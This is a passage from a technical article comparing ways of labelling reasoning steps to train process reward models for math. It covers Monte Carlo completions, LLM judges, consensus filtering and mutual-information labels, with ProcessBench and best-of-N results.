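However, that switch changes more than the completer. Small models wrote Math-Shepherd's solutions, which cover only GSM8K and MATH problems. The mistakes in these solutions may be cruder than those in ProcessBench, so a PRM trained on them could miss subtler mistakes even if every training label were correct.

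Calibration could also explain some of the contrast. A PRM that scores every step lower will flag more errors and clear fewer correct solutions. But calibration can't explain the effect of the judge. When the judge's labels replaced the completion labels on the same solutions, the share of errors found nearly doubled and the share of correct solutions cleared rose by 41 points. A shift in the scores would have improved one and worsened the other. Isolating the effect of the completer in the same way would require running two completers on one set of solutions and training the same model on each set of labels.

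### Keeping only the labels that a judge confirms

Zhang and colleagues also combined the two methods in what they call consensus filtering. They kept a solution only if the judge and the completions placed the first error at the same step. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions met this condition.

When the two methods disagree about a solution, at least one must be wrong. A disagreement rate of 60% therefore means that their error rates average at least 30%. The figure doesn't show how many of the errors each method makes, but it fits Ding and colleagues' finding that completions misplaced the first error in about half of ProcessBench solutions.

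The PRM trained on the surviving solutions, 40% of the data, reached an F1 of 46.3, almost the same as the 46.5 from training on the judge's labels for all 860,000 solutions. The discarded solutions therefore seem to have contributed little. But the surviving labels also match the judge's, so a random 40% of the judge's labels might have done just as well. The team reports no test of this.

The filter made a much bigger difference to the larger dataset, where it kept 1.5 million of 3 million examples. It also separated hard labels from soft ones:

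| Labels | F1 before filtering | F1 after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 40.2 | 66.5 |
| Soft | 40.2 | 49.3 |

After filtering, the hard labels match the judge's up to the first error, but the soft labels are still the completer's success rates. In the earlier problem about multiples of 3 and 5, the true step "There are 19 multiples of 5 below 100" had a soft label of 0.375. If the judge confirms that solution's error, a PRM trained on hard labels learns that the step is correct, while one trained on soft labels learns to score it 0.375. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the labels were too noisy before filtering for this difference to show.

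This is some of the best evidence that value is a poor training target for a model that has to find errors, because the comparison uses the same solutions with different targets. But the team also used a different loss function for each kind of label, and some of the 17-point gap might disappear with a cut-off better suited to soft scores.

Increasing the filtered data from 350,000 to 1.5 million examples also raised the F1 from 46.3 to 66.5, whereas more than tripling the unfiltered data had made no difference. The PRM the team eventually released, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, scores 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6% in best-of-8, beating the PRM trained on human labels on both tests. A PRM can evidently become much better at finding errors without getting worse at picking answers.

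### Can completions match human labels?

Math-Shepherd gave an early response to doubts about its labels. PRMs trained on them were better at choosing among LLaMA2-70B's solutions to MATH problems than PRMs trained on PRM800K. The paper offers two reasons: its dataset was four times larger, and PRM800K's annotators had labelled solutions from GPT-4, which differ from those of the open models in the test.

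This is a fair argument for generating labels on the kind of solutions that a PRM will later judge. It is little evidence that the labels are accurate, because the test checks only final answers. The advantage also seems to depend on the PRM judging solutions like those it was trained on. When Zhang and colleagues had PRMs choose among a Qwen model's solutions, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data did slightly worse than the one trained on PRM800K when solutions were ranked by the product of their step scores or by their lowest step score, and slightly better when they were ranked by their last step score.

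Noisy labels can still be useful for training. Reinforcement learning with rewards from Math-Shepherd's PRM raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% when an outcome reward model supplied the rewards. But Math-Shepherd also reports that its 7-billion-parameter reward models chose worse answers as the number of candidates grew. One plausible reason is that a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the PRM overrates.

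Ding and colleagues have a stronger reply, because they tested error finding. They trained a PRM on 197,000 examples labelled without any outside judge, using their methods for selecting problems and reweighting labels. Its F1 on ProcessBench was 59.1, against 56.5 for PRM800K. Even with 101,000 examples labelled by a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the F1 was 56.8. (They also report a gain of 39.2 points, but that is relative to the untrained language model acting as a judge, not to a PRM trained on ordinary completion labels.)

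*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* reported a similar result in 2026. Removing open corrections and then repeatedly revising the labels raised the F1 from 30.4 to 57.4. Best-of-8 accuracy also rose, from 71.5% to 75.9%, so the two tests agree here too. The method uses a 7-billion-parameter judge to find the corrections, in addition to completions.

Both averages hide the same weakness:

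| Training labels | Average F1 | Omni-MATH errors found | Correct Omni-MATH solutions cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 56.5 | 29.8% | 86.3% |
| Selected and reweighted completions | 59.1 | 37.8% | 53.1% |
| Completions with corrections removed and labels revised | 57.4 | 32.9% | 61.9% |
| Completions and a 72B judge in agreement | 73.5 | 55.2% | 83.0% |

The two PRMs that don't use a large judge find more errors than the one trained on human labels, but they reject 38% to 47% of correct solutions to the hardest problems. Ding and colleagues' lead over PRM800K comes from GSM8K and MATH. Their PRM scores lower on OlympiadBench, at 45.9 against 50.7, and is level on Omni-MATH. The way they selected problems may be partly responsible, because it leaves out those that the completer rarely solves.

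Other work from 2026 asks whether completions are needed at all. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, label a step by how it changes a language model's probabilities for possible final answers. Let $q$ be the problem, $s_i$ the step, $A$ the right answer and $\tilde{A}_1, \dots, \tilde{A}_M$ some plausible wrong answers. The reward is

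$$r_i = \log \frac{p(A \mid q, s_i)}{p(A \mid q)} - \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \log \frac{p(\tilde{A}_m \mid q, s_i)}{p(\tilde{A}_m \mid q)}$$

If a step doubles the probability of the right answer, 46, and halves that of a wrong answer, 52, its reward is about 1.4. The model only calculates the probabilities of given answers, so labelling took 16% of the time that completions needed.

Lee and colleagues labelled the same 80,000 solutions from Math-Shepherd's data in several ways and trained a 4-billion-parameter PRM on each set of labels. The PRM trained on the share of successful completions had an average F1 of 27.7 on ProcessBench. The average was 34.6 with their own method, and 36.8 when they used completions for the first step and their method for the rest. Setlur and colleagues' mixture of value and progress did almost as well, at 36.6. That mixture is also computed from completions,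 so much of the weakness of the ordinary labels seems to come from using the value alone.

Like the progress reward, the new labels don't distinguish a harmless false remark from a true but routine step. They also don't solve the problem with sound steps. On Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on the new labels found 17.5% of the errors, up from 11.5% for the PRM trained on completion-based labels, but it cleared 42.3% of the correct solutions, down from 53.9%.
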